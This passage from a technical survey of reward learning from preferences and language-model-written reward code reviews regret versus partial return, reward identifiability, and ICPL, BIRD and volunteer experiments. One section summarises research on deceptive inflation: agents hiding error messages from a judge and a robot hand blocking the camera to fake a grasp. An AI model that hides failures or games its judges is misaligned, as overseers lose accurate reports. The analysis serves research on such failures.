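Suppose the reward is code with three terms: a penalty for moving, a bonus for reaching the goal, and the value of a coin. The first two are already correct, and an algorithm has to work out the third from many judgements of A and B. If the algorithm uses the same account as the judge, it finds the correct value, 1.

Now suppose the judge compares segments by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The judge's choices imply that B's score is 4 higher than A's. Both segments contain three moves, so their partial returns differ only by the two coins. The algorithm can therefore fit the choices only by setting a coin's value to −2. If two routes to the goal are equally long, an agent trained on this reward will take the one without coins.

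With the accounts swapped, the choices imply that B's regret is 2 higher than A's, which requires a coin to be worth 4. An agent trained on this reward collects both coins before going to the goal and loses 4 points under the true reward by doing so. More comparisons of the same pair would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong value.

A reward that can assign any number to any step works better. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied such rewards when judges go by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns minus the regret of each step, called the optimal advantage. In the delivery task, this is 0 for a move towards the goal, −2 for an ordinary move away, and −1 for a move away that collects a coin. The payment of 50 is missing, but an agent that maximises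 these numbers still behaves correctly, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why methods based on partial return work as well as they do.

Reward code usually lacks this flexibility because it has only a few named terms, and adjusting their weights can't produce the optimal advantage unless some term measures progress. Using the wrong account therefore seems more dangerous for methods that fit numbers in existing code than for methods that learn a neural reward.

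Knox and colleagues (2022) collected choices from people hired online in a similar delivery task. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned using regret led to better policies. But to judge by regret, people need to recognise the best behaviour, which is harder with a 21-joint humanoid than on a small grid. They also have to imagine how an unfinished recording would continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) make this point about unfinished chains of reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, where a judge's preference can reverse depending on whether they expect a good or a bad ending. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed which account people followed, both through training and by wording the questions differently.

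Showing whole attempts avoids much of the problem. Regret and partial return predict the same choices if both recordings start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and if chance doesn't affect the outcomes. ICPL's videos of complete jumps come closer to meeting these conditions than clips of one or two seconds do.

### Rewards that no comparisons can tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards would be impossible to tell apart even if the account were correct and people answered every possible question any number of times. They assumed that people judge behaviour by its total reward.

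If judges compare whole rollouts, their choices reveal nothing about rewards in situations that the agent can never reach. They also can't reveal potential shaping, which assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), with 0 for the end of the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the total rewards of all complete rollouts from the same start change by the same amount.

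In the delivery task, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A move towards the goal then has a reward of 0 instead of −1, and an ordinary move away has a reward of −2. The total reward for every complete trip from the start rises by 5, so comparing complete trips cannot reveal the change.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity is mostly harmless when training an agent, and a well-shaped reward can make learning faster. The ambiguity matters more to someone who reads reward code to find out what the judges wanted. One program might penalize every move and another only moves away from the goal, even though both fit the same choices equally well. Since the judges' choices can't distinguish between these criteria, the language model determines which one appears in the code.

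Comparing short clips of every length, down to single steps, would remove this ambiguity and determine the reward of every possible step. But partial return and regret can predict different choices for clips that stop before the episode ends.

These results also depend on judges making mistakes at the rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If a judge chooses A over B 98% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, the frequencies show that B is much further below A than C is. A judge who always picks the higher total reveals only the order. In an example from Knox and colleagues, similar to the earlier gamble, taking the gamble is best if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so the choices can't show which action is best. ICPL records each choice once, so it has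 no frequencies to learn from.

If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to both totals and changes no choice. This is a particular problem when a task can end early, because the constant can reverse which behaviour is best. If the reward for each move changes from −1 to +1, an agent that hurried to the goal now does best never to reach it.

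The optimal advantage has the same weakness. Adding 1.5 to each of its values in the delivery task gives a move towards the goal a reward of 1.5 and an ordinary move back a reward of −0.5. The agent can then collect a reward of 1 per round trip by moving back and forth forever. In 2023, Knox and colleagues tested this kind of failure in 1,080 runs on small grids. In 75 of them, using the learned advantage as a reward changed how well the agent did compared with simply taking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the change was in the direction they had predicted from whether going in circles gave a positive total reward. Adding recordings that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every extra step, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

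The comparisons also have to be linked, because a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives meaningful differences only between items that a chain of comparisons connects (*ResponseRank*, 2025). If a person compares jumps only within each round, their choices don't show whether the worst jump of round four beats the best of round one. REvolve links rounds by pairing new videos with old ones, and ICPL adds a few links by having the person compare the round winners at the end.

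With several judges, there may be no reward that matches the majority's preferences. Suppose one judge ranks three drives X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that whether such a cycle arises depends on which differences a reward can express. A reward that can't distinguish X from Z avoids the cycle, but only by ignoring a real preference. A reward with more features can express more of what people want, but also more of their disagreements. When a language model writes the reward code, the variables and terms it chooses determine which disagreements can appear.

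Skalse and colleagues also warn about learning a reward in simulation and using it on a real robot. If the reward depends on where each action leads, and actions lead to different places in the two settings, comparisons from the simulation may barely constrain the reward where the settings differ.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

All of this assumes that the judge knows what happened in the recording. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, the judge sees observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares the total rewards expected under that belief. The learning algorithm wrongly treats the choices as judgements of the real events. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always look the same, it learns

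G_obs = the total reward that the judge expects, given what they saw,

instead of G, the total reward that the agent actually earned. Training then produces whichever policy looks best to the judge.

Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as how far G_obs exceeds G, and underestimation error as how far it falls below G. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better than the truly optimal one and the judge overestimates it by more. Overjustification means that the judge underestimates the policy by less than the truly optimal one, but the policy earns less real reward.

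They illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while a judge reads the log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the judge is not suspicious enough of a clean log, training favours hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation. In another task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the judge finds long logs annoying. If the judge tends to assume that silence means the agent skipped the step, training favours the long log. This is overjustification, because the agent does something worse to prove it did the work.

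A real case of deceptive inflation occurred in 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a robot meant to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the objects. This was easier than grasping but looked like a grasp on video, so the judges rewarded it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. More comparisons of the original videos would have strengthened the wrong reward.

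If the algorithm knew exactly what the judge could see and believed, it could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated judges in four versions of their software tasks. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and the standard method found it in none. Some ambiguity can remain even after this correction. If an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The algorithm can then learn only an average value for the two cases from the judge's choices, and a reward that assigns a very high value to switching off the messages fits those choices perfectly. In one of the three successes, the theory left the best policy undetermined, and the researchers attributed the result to luck.

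Reward code changes how this problem arises. In the 2017 system, the agent trained directly on an estimate of the judges' approval, so any trick that won approval also earned reward. In ICPL, the agent trains on a program that reads the simulator's variables. If the program rewards contact between the fingers and the object, blocking the camera earns nothing. The judge's mistakes affect only the choice among candidates, and a run of 30 candidates offers few chances to find a policy that looks good by accident. The risk is probably smaller than in the 2017 system, but a judge who sees only the video may still choose a robot that presses painfully hard if it also scratches more visibly.

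The language model has more influence over the parts of the reward that depend on things the judge can't see. For example, it may include a penalty on contact force, on the assumption that care robots should be gentle. The judge's choices provide evidence for or against that penalty only through its side effects on visible behaviour.

People can also miss things that are in plain view. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

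η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the judge would find after careful thought, β is how much attention reaches that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first option. An even split can mean that Δ is near zero or that β is. The choices alone can't separate these explanations, and the Bradley–Terry model treats every even split as a tie. A humanoid that drags one foot for a moment in a long video could lose half its comparisons to one that doesn't, simply because few people notice.

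Attention that varies between pairs can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Judges attend closely when comparing B with C and much less when A is involved. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the fitted scores still put B above A because B's lead over C is so large. Inattention also raises the minimum number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better. That number grows with 1/(βΔ)², so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

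### How much a person can tell ICPL

The earlier estimate of 20 bits included only the choices that reach ICPL's language model. Each round's answer carries at most log₂(30) = 4.9 bits, so all five rounds give at most 24.5 bits, and the final choice among the five winners adds up to log₂(5) = 2.3. The person can therefore express at most about 27 bits in total.

This is a calculated ceiling, and the true figure must be lower, because a person reaches the ceiling only if all the answers are equally likely beforehand and they choose without error. Xing's results are consistent with this, since the limit on learning is the total information that judges attend to, not the number of answers.

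At best, 27 bits can distinguish about 120 million possibilities, far fewer than the number of possible programs. Even a small menu for writing rewards, with many fewer options than real reward code, can exceed that limit. With 50 variables, five mathematical shapes for each and ten settings for each shape, there are 2,500 possible terms and about 1.6 trillion sums of four different terms. If a person wanted one of these sums, and all were equally likely in advance, even a perfect procedure limited to 27 bits would find it at most once in about 13,000 tries.

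Choosing among existing proposals needs much less information. Picking one of the 30 programs in a run takes 4.9 bits. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that relatively few comparisons are enough in principle when the terms are known and only their weights are missing. With ideally chosen questions, 27 bits could set four weights to about one part in a hundred each. ICPL's questions are not ideal, since they depend on which six policies training happens to produce.

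These few bits can still be enough, because the language model's training makes some programs far more likely than others. If the reward a person wants is among the first few dozen the model would write, a handful of choices can pick it out. But if the model is very unlikely to write a particular term, or has no variable for it, the person may never get to choose a program that contains it. This fits the jumping trial described earlier, in which the volunteer kept choosing two-legged attempts but none of the six rounds of rewards included a term for using both legs.

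Written comments can carry much more information than choices. If each word in a ten-word comment could plausibly be any of 100, the comment could carry about 66 bits, more than twice as much as all the choices in an ICPL run. A comment can also mention something that no candidate has done, such as using the door handle.

People can give more information about a choice by tagging their reasons for it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people chose between recordings of a simulated off-road robot and tagged their reasons, such as smoothness or a safe distance from obstacles. The choice carries at most one bit, and five independent tags could add up to five more. The reward learned from 350 such answers raised the robot's success rate to 77.5%, from 67.5% with the task reward alone. This comparison doesn't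 show how much of the gain came from the reasons rather than the choices.

The extra bits help only if the model turns them into the right code, and people can't comment on what they failed to see. Someone watching the care robot could write a page about its movements without mentioning that it was pressing too hard.

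## Experiments with simulated judges

Most published tests of iterative reward design use a simulated judge instead of a person watching videos. The judge ranks the trained policies by a score that the researchers already have.

### Why researchers replace people with a formula

Researchers use simulated judges mainly because people would take too long to answer all the queries. To compare ICPL with older methods, Yu and colleagues ran three of those methods on nine tasks, five times each, with up to 15,000 preference queries per run. The runs with 15,000 queries alone add up to about two million. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, people would need 1,700 to 2,800 hours to answer them.

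A formula also gives the same answers every time, so one method can't look better than another because it happened to get a better judge. And because researchers know the formula, they can measure exactly how well an agent satisfies it. As Lee and colleagues point out, they can't do this with a real person, because nobody has direct access to a person's reward function.

A drawback of simulated judges is that people don't behave like formulas. Lee and colleagues considered perfect answers unrealistic, so they built five flawed judges to go with the perfect one. One follows the Bradley–Terry model and so makes most of its mistakes on close calls. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the case. A third is short-sighted and discounts each step's reward by a factor of 0.9 for every later step in the clip, so a step ten before the end counts about a third as much as the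 last one. The fourth skips a query when both clips are bad, and the fifth calls near-ties equal. The algorithms that often did badly with wrong answers coped well with skipped queries and ties. On a hard four-legged walking task, they did better with these last two judges than with one that always had to choose.

ICPL's simulated judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a judge instead watched six videos in random order, kept whichever of two seemed better each time, and got one comparison in ten wrong. The best video would be chosen about 71% of the time, and the four winning choices that reach ICPL's language model would all be right only about a quarter of the time.

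The formula also uses the simulator's variables directly, whereas a person has to estimate speeds and forces from a video. ICPL scores each policy by the highest value it reached at any checkpoint during training, but its videos show the agent at the end of training. An agent that learns to run and then gets worse therefore keeps its highest score, even though a person would see only the worse behaviour.

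Simulated judges therefore don't show what people notice or how consistent they are. They are useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how much the best possible choices by a judge contribute to the result, and how much the language model's grounding contributes.

### ICPL on nine robot tasks

*ICPL* uses nine tasks from IsaacGym, a GPU-based robot simulator. In the easiest, a cart balances a pole. In Ant and Humanoid, a four-legged and a two-legged robot must run as fast as possible, and the score is the distance covered per time step. In ShadowHand and AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object to one target orientation after another, and the score is the number of successes in a row.

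A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the rewards in the standard run of five rounds and 49 queries. In each round, the simulated judge picked the best and worst candidates by their task scores, which GPT-4 had no access to.

The three older methods, PEBBLE, PrefPPO (an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues) and SURF, learn a neural reward from scratch. SURF extends PEBBLE by using the reward network's confident predictions to label extra pairs. Yu and colleagues ran each method with 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 queries. They also ran Eureka, with six candidates per round, as an approximate upper limit, because its prompt includes the actual scores.

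Every method reached the maximum score on two of the tasks, balancing a pole and a ball. On the other seven, ICPL beat all the older methods at every number of queries. It scored 9.23 on Humanoid, against 6.16 for the best older method, 12.04 against 9.36 on Ant, and 13.23 against 0.32 on ShadowHand.

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold, roughly the ratio of 1,500 queries to 49. The ShadowHand results suggest that a ratio of queries is the wrong way to describe ICPL's advantage. PEBBLE scored 0.26 on that task with 49 queries and 0.25 with 15,000, all answered perfectly, so a shortage of answers can't be what limited it.

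The older methods may have done badly partly because of how the researchers adapted them. Episodes in these tasks vary in length, so the researchers had the simulated judge compare whole episodes rather than short clips, and left out SURF's data augmentation for the same reason. They did give these methods a more informative judge, based on the detailed hand-written reward rather than the plain task score, but PrefPPO did about as badly with either judge.

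ICPL's results were close to Eureka's on all seven tasks, and slightly better on four. A method that receives only rankings shouldn't normally beat one that also receives the scores, so the differences are probably mostly due to chance. The similarity suggests that a ranking gives the language model most of the information it can use from this kind of judge.

### What the language model contributes before any feedback

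ICPL differs from the older methods both in using a language model and in giving that model feedback. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yu and colleagues also tried open-loop sampling. They had GPT-4 write 30 rewards from the task description and the environment's code, without feedback, and counted only the best one.

On ShadowHand, the best method without a language model scored 0.32, open-loop sampling 9.48 and ICPL 13.23. Open-loop sampling therefore achieved 71% of ICPL's improvement over that method (9.16 of 12.91 points). The last column below gives this percentage for the other tasks.

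| Task | Best older method | Open-loop sampling | ICPL | Eureka | Share of the gap covered without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 | 0% |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 | 70% |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 | 71% |
| Quadcopter (hovering) | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 | 90% |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 | 95% |
| Anymal (following commands) | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 | 99% |
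| Franka (opening a cabinet) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

On six of the seven tasks, ICPL had most of its advantage over the older methods before the language model received any feedback. GPT-4 could already connect "spin the object to a target orientation" with the right variables, and the older methods never learned this from comparisons.

On Ant, by contrast, PEBBLE with 1,500 queries did as well as open-loop sampling, so the language model's knowledge alone gave ICPL no lead, and all of ICPL's advantage appeared after feedback. This result depends on the baseline, because PEBBLE did worse with 15,000 queries than with 1,500. Measured from that lower score, open-loop sampling covers 23% of the gap between PEBBLE and ICPL.

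Open-loop sampling still needs a judge to pick the best of the 30 policies. This takes 29 comparisons, while ICPL takes 49. The percentages attributed to grounding therefore include some improvement that comes from selection, so grounding alone must contribute less than they indicate.

The language model may also have seen these tasks before. Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers, because open-loop sampling did worse than ICPL. This rules out perfect recall but not partial recall, which would help both methods and is possible because IsaacGym's code is public. Grounding might help less on a robot that nobody has written about.

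### Best-of-many scores and large spreads

The table gives the highest result of five runs for each method. An ICPL run trains 30 policies and keeps the highest score, so each ICPL figure is the best of 150 policies, while the figure for an older method, which trains one agent per run, is the best of five. This favours ICPL, though it can hardly explain a difference as large as the one on ShadowHand. On Humanoid, ICPL took 16.4 hours and PEBBLE with 1,500 queries took 16.6, so ICPL did not have more training time than every other method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects the strongest candidate, and report that ICPL's average scores also beat the older methods.

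ICPL and open-loop sampling trained the same number of policies, so this comparison is fairer, but the results vary widely between runs. On Humanoid, ICPL leads by 0.92 points, with standard deviations of 0.93 for ICPL and 1.63 for open-loop sampling. With five runs each, that lead could easily be due to chance. The leads on Ant (2.7 points) and ShadowHand (3.8 points) are larger than either method's standard deviation.

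Taking the best run may hide some of the benefit of feedback. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so this scoring favours the method with more variable results, which was usually open-loop sampling. Subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from each figure gives a rough estimate of the average run, and widens the gap between the methods from 0.9 points to 1.7 on Humanoid and from 3.8 to 4.4 on ShadowHand. Five runs are too few to estimate a spread well, but the pattern is plausible because feedback gives a run that starts badly some chance of recovering, whereas open-loop sampling has no way to correct a set of 30 poor rewards.

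Training also adds variation. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy on each final reward five times with different random seeds. Their own method, which builds rewards from a stored pool of reusable terms, produced a final reward for ShadowHand that averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, so the same program must have produced very good policies in some runs and very poor ones in others. Methods like ICPL train only one policy per reward, so when a person or a formula compares two policies, the judgement partly reflects chance differences between the training runs.

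This makes progress within a single run hard to interpret. In one Humanoid run described in *ICPL*, the best reward of the first round was

R = 0.5 × speed + 0.25 × closeness to a target speed + 0.25 × smallness of the actions.

The best scores of the five rounds were 5.80, 6.11, 7.92, 8.13 and 8.23. For the first four rounds the model kept the same three terms and only changed numbers, raising the speed weight from 0.5 to 0.8. In the last round it added a term for staying upright, with a weight of 0.1. The score rose most in the third round, after the model raised the speed weight from 0.6 to 0.7 and made some equally small adjustments elsewhere. These changes may have helped, or the third round may just have had a lucky training run.

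Although the judge in this run considered only the distance covered, the final reward also contained criteria for small actions and an upright posture, which came from the language model's ideas about running. The judge's choices could support these criteria only if meeting them happened to make the humanoid faster, or at least didn't slow it down much.

### Removing parts of the feedback

ICPL's prompt includes the judge's two choices and information about past winners. Yu and colleagues tested versions with parts of this prompt removed. One version left out the record of how past winners' terms had changed during training. Another also left out the descriptions of how past winners differed. The most reduced version also dropped the bad example, so the model received only the current winner and its term values.

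They conclude that the components help, since the full method is among the top two on eight of the nine tasks. The individual scores are less convincing. On five of the seven harder tasks, one of the reduced versions got the highest score, though on the cabinet task the margin was 0.0001. On ShadowHand, the most reduced version scored 13.66 and the full method 13.23. The clearest evidence for the full prompt comes from the cabinet task, where the score fell from 1.00 to 0.51 with the most reduced version, and from Ant, where leaving out the training record lowered the score by 1.5 points.

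Picking the bad example takes four of the judge's nine comparisons in each round. Once the history was gone from the prompt, removing the bad example as well raised the score on four of the seven harder tasks and lowered it on three. Without the bad examples, a whole run would take 29 comparisons instead of 49, and picking the best of 30 open-loop samples also takes 29. These experiments give little reason to think that the 20 extra comparisons are worth making, at least with a judge who never makes mistakes.

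### Six methods under matched conditions

Each method's inventors usually test it with their own language model, training code and tasks, so their published scores are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, deals with this by rebuilding the methods in one shared program, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD). BIRD represents each method as a list of settings, such as how many candidates it generates and how it selects among them. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it.

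The researchers compared six published methods on 21 tasks. Ten come from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like open a drawer or put a peg in a hole. Five are standard tests of simulated movement, four are care tasks such as feeding a patient, and two involve a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method had five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD, which works on one reward at a time and trained only four policies per search.

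Four of the other methods selected rewards using the benchmark's own signals: Eureka, R\*, REvolve and RF-Agent, which organises past rewards into a search tree. The sixth, RDA, used a vision-language model to rate how well each agent completed the task. No people took part in any of the searches.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid ones. Among the other methods, none was consistently and clearly better than any other. In these experiments, a formula replaced REvolve's human judges and did the ranking, using Meta-World's record of success and, on the other tasks, the reference reward. The result is therefore evidence for how REvolve stores and recombines rewards, but not for the value of its human feedback.

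Storing and recombining may not be the explanation either. The researchers tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied, on nine tasks with five runs each. Separate populations, the most distinctive feature of REvolve, had no clear benefit in these tests. Neither did keeping 16 surviving candidates, showing the model the environment's source code, or reporting the values of individual reward terms. Eureka and ICPL had both described the last of these as important.

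Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by whether they succeeded at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 tests, about one choice would probably look clearly helpful by chance even if none had any effect. The other 26 may well have effects too small or too variable to detect on nine tasks. Still, most of the choices in these methods had no measurable benefit outside the settings they were invented for.

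The same researchers also tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. They tried 24 variations on RDA using four Meta-World tasks and called the best one ERA-U, which ranks candidates with a model judge. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks them with the benchmark's own signal. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second, and the order was the same on tasks not used for tuning, so an exact judge was better than a fallible one. But ERA-U also ranked above Eureka, R\* and RF-Agent, which all had the exact signal, so a good procedure can make up for a less accurate judge.

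All of these rankings measure success by the benchmark score, which on some tasks agrees poorly with people's ratings of the same behaviour.

### Many candidates or many rounds

If each policy takes the same amount of compute to train, a researcher with fixed compute can try many rewards at once or revise a few repeatedly. BIRD's most direct test of feedback varied this split using Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks. With 16 candidates in total, the split can range from a single round of 16, in which the model gets no feedback, to 16 rounds of one, in which every reward after the first is a revision.

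On seven of the ten tasks, the split made no clear difference. The single round did worst on the other three, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. The researchers conclude that feedback helps on tasks the model hasn't already solved.

They also ran the test with 80 candidates in total, and the advantage of feedback disappeared even on hard tasks. Compared with five rounds of 16 on the three hardest tasks, ten rounds of eight scored 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and a single round of 80, with no feedback, scored 0.04 higher. Neither difference was statistically clear. Decreasing or increasing the number of candidates from round to round also made little difference.

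Simple probability explains much of this. If each reward the model writes has an independent chance p of being good enough, then the chance of getting at least one good reward in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 10%, the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is 96%, and feedback can hardly improve on that. If p = 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Feedback that made good rewards more likely would then help a lot, but so would more tries, since 80 of them raise the chance to 55%. Feedback matters most when good rewards are rare and training takes too much compute to allow many attempts.

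More attempts also take more of a human judge's time. A formula can pick the best of 80 policies instantly, while a person would need 79 comparisons. People also can't easily wait through dozens of rounds that each involve hours of training. BIRD's test leaves out both the comparisons and the waiting, so it shows how to use a training budget but not how to use a person's time.

Extra rounds also brought smaller and smaller gains in the comparison of the six methods. The researchers suggest that this is because later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. They also found that five rounds did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own rewards. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, Eureka gained early from its 16 candidates per round and then levelled off. On a task in which two robot hands throw and catch an object,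 it got much worse after a strong first round.

### Feedback as models improve

A better language model should write a good reward more often, which raises p and leaves less for feedback to improve. The evidence mostly fits this, although better models may also make better use of feedback.

When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the 2024 model GPT-4o in their method, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its original level. Removing any one of the method's main components reduced performance less, to between 53% and 73%. GPT-4o kept 86% of the performance on Ant but only 4% on a task that involves unscrewing a bottle cap. The language model both writes the first rewards and interprets the feedback, so this experiment can't show which job GPT-4o did worse.

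Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined the effect of the feedback more closely. They used small grid worlds where, for example, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A program measured how often the agent succeeded and how much reward it received, and reported likely faults to the language model, such as a reward function that gives the agent points for walking in circles.

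With rewards from Claude Haiku 4.5, agents solved the key-and-door task 58% of the time after one attempt at a reward and 98% after up to three revisions based on feedback. On a harder task, with a key hidden off a corridor, success rose from 31% to 87%. Feedback may not account for all of this improvement, because the prompt for revisions also contained general advice about common mistakes in reward design, which the prompt for single attempts did not.

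When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the measured results, without the general advice or the specific warnings, success fell to 69% on the first task and 12% on the second. Restoring only the general advice raised it to 88% and 71%. This advice was the same for every reward, so much of the apparent benefit of feedback came from knowledge the researchers had written down before training any agent. The measured results alone helped little, and on the corridor task performance was worse than after a single attempt.

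They then gave single attempts the same advice and a full description of the environment, and compared them with revised rewards from Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tasks. Revision made no statistically significant difference in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple testing. Each comparison had only ten runs, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Generating several rewards was also competitive with revision when both used the same number of model calls and training episodes.

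The formula above would predict that last result. Single rewards for the key-and-door task varied widely in quality, while repeated training on the same reward gave almost identical results. If roughly 58% of rewards work, four independent tries will include a working one about 97% of the time, nearly the same as the success rate after revision. Wang and colleagues found that chance variation between training runs mattered more in simulated robot tasks, where revising or replacing a reward can't help as much.

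So with strong models, feedback about a score seems to add little on easy tasks and a moderate amount on hard ones when the budget is small. These experiments may be close to the worst case for feedback, though, because the judge's score measures roughly what the task description specifies. For example, the description "make the ant run as fast as possible" already contains the judge's main criterion.

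A harder test would give the simulated judge a preference that the description leaves out, such as for an ant that keeps its body low. The model could then learn this criterion only from the judge's choices. Open-loop sampling might produce a low-running ant by chance, but a better model wouldn't necessarily do so more often, and might do so less often if its rewards all came closer to the usual idea of good running.

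## Trials with people as judges

Unlike most simulated judges, people may want things that the task description leaves out, but they may also misread what they see on the screen. Researchers have run only a few trials in which people guide a language model that writes rewards, and none is large.

### Volunteers on five robot tasks

For *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues repeated part of their simulated experiment with people as judges. They recruited seven students, aged 19 to 30, through posters on campus. Five worked on IsaacGym tasks, which have a benchmark score, and two worked on the human-like jump. None had experience with the tasks.

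After picking the best and worst videos of a round, a volunteer waited several hours while the next policies trained. One run took two to three days. On the IsaacGym tasks, the volunteers had to estimate performance by eye. To compare running robots, they looked at how long each took to cover the same distance. For the robot hands, they could watch how often the target orientation changed, because a new target appears whenever the hand reaches the old one.

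The table shows the best of five runs for each kind of judge. The gains are relative to open-loop sampling.

| Task | Open-loop sampling | Human judges | Simulated judge | Gain with human judges | Gain with simulated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 | −0.0183 | −0.0195 | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 | 1.0% | 11.1% |
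| ShadowHand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 | 13.3% | 39.6% |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4% with human judges, though the five gains they list average 18.0%. Most of the average gain comes from the quadcopter, whose scores are so close to zero that an improvement of 0.023 is a 55% gain. The standard deviation between quadcopter runs was about 0.3, more than ten times the improvement. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is 8.7% with human judges and 21.1% with the simulated judge.

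The average also depends on which tasks the researchers included. They left out three of the nine because GPT-4 solved them without feedback, so people had nothing to improve. Counting those three as gains of zero would lower the average to about 11%. They also left out the robotic dog, because viewers could not see whether it was obeying. This was a sensible way to choose tasks, but it means the results apply only where success is visible on video.

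GPT-4o wrote the rewards in the volunteers' trials, while the open-loop scores come from the simulated experiment, which used the older GPT-4. The change of model may therefore explain some of the gain, or some of the shortfall against the simulated judge.

The scoring, however, put the volunteers at a disadvantage. Their score for a run was that of the video they finally chose, whereas the open-loop score was that of the best of 30 policies according to the benchmark's formula. Without the formula, someone would also have to choose the best open-loop policy by eye, and would sometimes choose the wrong one.

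Comparing only the best of five runs may also hide some of the benefit of human feedback. On all five tasks, results varied less with human judges than with open-loop sampling. On Ant, the standard deviation was 0.37 with people and 2.35 without feedback. Subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the best score, the same rough correction used for the simulated experiments, gives an estimated average Ant score of 10.7 with people and 6.6 without. On ShadowHand, the estimates are 9.7 and 6.6. If these estimates are about right, the volunteers helped mainly by preventing bad runs. This would fit a remark by Yu and colleagues that volunteers could filter out very poor policies even when they could not measure performance accurately.

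The paper does not make clear how many people contributed to each result. It describes each volunteer as having "a specific task" but also five experiments, "one for each task". If one person guided all five runs of a task, a difference in results between tasks could be due to who guided them.

### One volunteer's choices

Yu and colleagues describe one humanoid run in detail. The first six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94 on the benchmark, but the volunteer did not know these scores. The volunteer ruled out the two worst because the robots were mostly spinning, and correctly judged two others to be slow. That left the policies that scored 4.52 and 5.94. The volunteer estimated speed from how soon a robot ran out of the frame, but these two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the slower one.

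In the fourth round, the volunteer again missed the best policy, picking one that scored 6.36 instead of the one that scored 6.81. The run ended at 6.98, well below the best open-loop score of 8.31 but above the rough corrected estimate of 6.4 for an average open-loop run. The mistakes probably did limited harm because the volunteer was still choosing among the better runners.

The volunteer was choosing by speed, but the first reward chosen also had terms for staying upright, force, joint angles and the size of the actions. All five chosen rewards kept these terms. Three of them were even written backwards. For the total force f on the joints, for example, the first reward subtracts

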